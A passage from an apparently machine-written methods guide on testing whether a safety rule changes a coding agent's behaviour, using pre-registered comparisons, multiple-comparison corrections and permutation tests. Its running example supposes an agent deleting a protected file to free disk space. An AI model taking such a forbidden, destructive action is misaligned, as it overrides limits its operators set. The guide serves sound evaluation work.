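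The tester may learn more from tasks where deleting a protected file would help, such as when the disk is full and the file is large, than from more runs of the same easy tasks. This works only if the unconstrained agent sometimes deletes the file. The results then show whether the rule changes the agent's behavior under those conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in normal use.

### Choosing the measure in advance

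The p-value of 0.0014 is valid because the tester chose one main comparison before seeing the results. Suppose the tester had instead compared the arms at each of 40 steps and reported the largest difference. If the rule had no effect and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Steps in the same run are related, so the actual chance would usually be lower, but still well above 5%.

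The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, the threshold is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The p-value of 0.0014 is strong evidence if this was the one planned comparison, but if it was the best of 40, the result is inconclusive because the p-value is above the corrected threshold.

Picking a step that looks important after reading the traces has the same problem, even without calculating 40 p-values. The tester can search the traces for ideas, but should then check the chosen step on new tasks.

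Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, shows how much a promising result can shrink on new tasks. Nguyen tried several changes to a coding agent on 48 tasks, and in three rounds the best version beat the original by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 percentage points. On new tasks, these versions scored 0.35 points below, 0.39 points below and 4.10 points above the original, and none met the registered criteria. Nguyen estimates that the best of five versions would beat the original by 2.4 points on average even if none of the changes had any effect.

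Removing tasks after seeing the results is worse. In Nguyen's simulations of changes with no effect, the decision rule passed fewer than 2% of the changes, but it passed 32% to 41% when the simulated researcher dropped the worst tasks afterwards.

### A registered experiment with five arms

Nguyen's main experiment is a good model for the procedure, although it tested prompt differences rather than a safety constraint. Nguyen was developing an agent for a coding competition with Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model and wanted local tests to match the official ones. In an early setup, the model's name on the local server contained "gemma4", which led the agent software to label tool results differently from the official system. The agent still ran normally. It solved three and five of 24 tasks in two local runs and four in each of two runs on the competition's platform, so the scores didn't reveal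 the mistake.

The experiment compared the official prompt format with four variations. It ran each of the five versions four times on each of 231 tasks from 15 software projects, for 4,620 runs. For each task and repeat, the five versions ran one after another in a varied order, so changes in server load would affect them about equally. Nguyen does not describe a shared sampling seed. The registration fixed the tasks, the analysis and a cut-off time before the first run, and the results stayed hidden until that cut-off.

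A separate program then reconstructed all 75,606 requests to the model and checked that each run's prompts contained the intended variation and no other difference. Every run passed. Someone testing a safety rule could use the same check to confirm that the prompts in the two arms differ by only one sentence until the agents' own actions diverge.

The agent solved 23.8% of tasks with the official format.

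| Variation | Requests it changed | Change in solve rate (95% interval), points |
|---|---|---|
| Different label on tool results | 89% | −0.3 (−2.8 to +2.2) |
| No summaries of long histories | 21% | +0.2 (−2.0 to +2.5) |
| Earlier reasoning removed | 90% | −2.1 (−4.4 to +0.4) |
| Different prompt template | 85% | +0.8 (−1.4 to +2.9) |

Nguyen detected no effect on the solve rate. The smallest p-value was 0.44 after correction for four comparisons. Intervals widened to account for all four comparisons do not rule out a drop of 5.1 points or a gain of 3.5.

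The test extends the discordant-pair method to repeated runs. For each task, Nguyen subtracted the number of successes with the official format from the number with the variation, giving a score from −4 to +4. If the variation has no effect, a score of +2 is as likely as −2. The test therefore adds up the scores and compares the total with the totals from every possible combination of plus and minus signs on those scores. With one run per task, this is the same as the exact test above.

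Removing the earlier reasoning did seem to change how the agent worked. Runs took 137 seconds on average instead of 78, and 11.5% ended unsolved at the time limit, compared with 1.8% for the official format. This resembles the "changed actions" row in the decision table. The registered tests did not include these comparisons, so they need confirmation.

### If no seed can be set

If the model doesn't accept a seed, the tester has to run each arm several times per task. Zhu had no access to seeds and ran each case five times per model. In a separate check that ran each of 192 prompts three times without changing it, the agent's action differed between runs for 14 prompts.

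Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a way to test whether outputs differ more between two prompts than between repeats of one. For an agent, the steps are:

1. Run both arms several times on each task.
2. Calculate the average difference between runs from different arms and between runs within each arm.
3. Subtract the within-arm average from the between-arm average.
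4. Shuffle the arm labels among the runs of each task many times, and repeat the calculation each time.
5. Take the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The tester has to shuffle whole runs, not the differences between them, because each run appears in several comparisons. If each repeat has its own environment seed, the tester should swap labels only between runs with the same seed.

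Suppose that on one task the agent deletes the file in three of five unconstrained runs and one of five constrained runs. Of the 10 pairs of unconstrained runs, six differ in outcome. Of the 10 constrained pairs, four differ, so the within-arm average is 50%. Of the 25 pairs with one run from each arm, 14 differ, or 56%. The gap is 6 points, but 52% of the ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five give a gap at least as large. One task therefore gives almost no evidence that the arms differ, and the tester has to average the gap over many tasks.

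Yang and colleagues used this kind of shuffling on 100 medical cases, with 10 answers per prompt for each case. Cases where all 20 answers from the two prompts agreed added no information, and in some comparisons only seven cases had any disagreement. Tasks where the agent never considers a deletion would likewise add no information to a constraint test.

A larger gap between arms than within them shows that behaviour changed, but not that it became safer. To test whether violations fell, the tester can calculate the difference in violation rates between arms for each task and apply Nguyen's test with plus and minus signs. The placebo arm also needs several runs per task.
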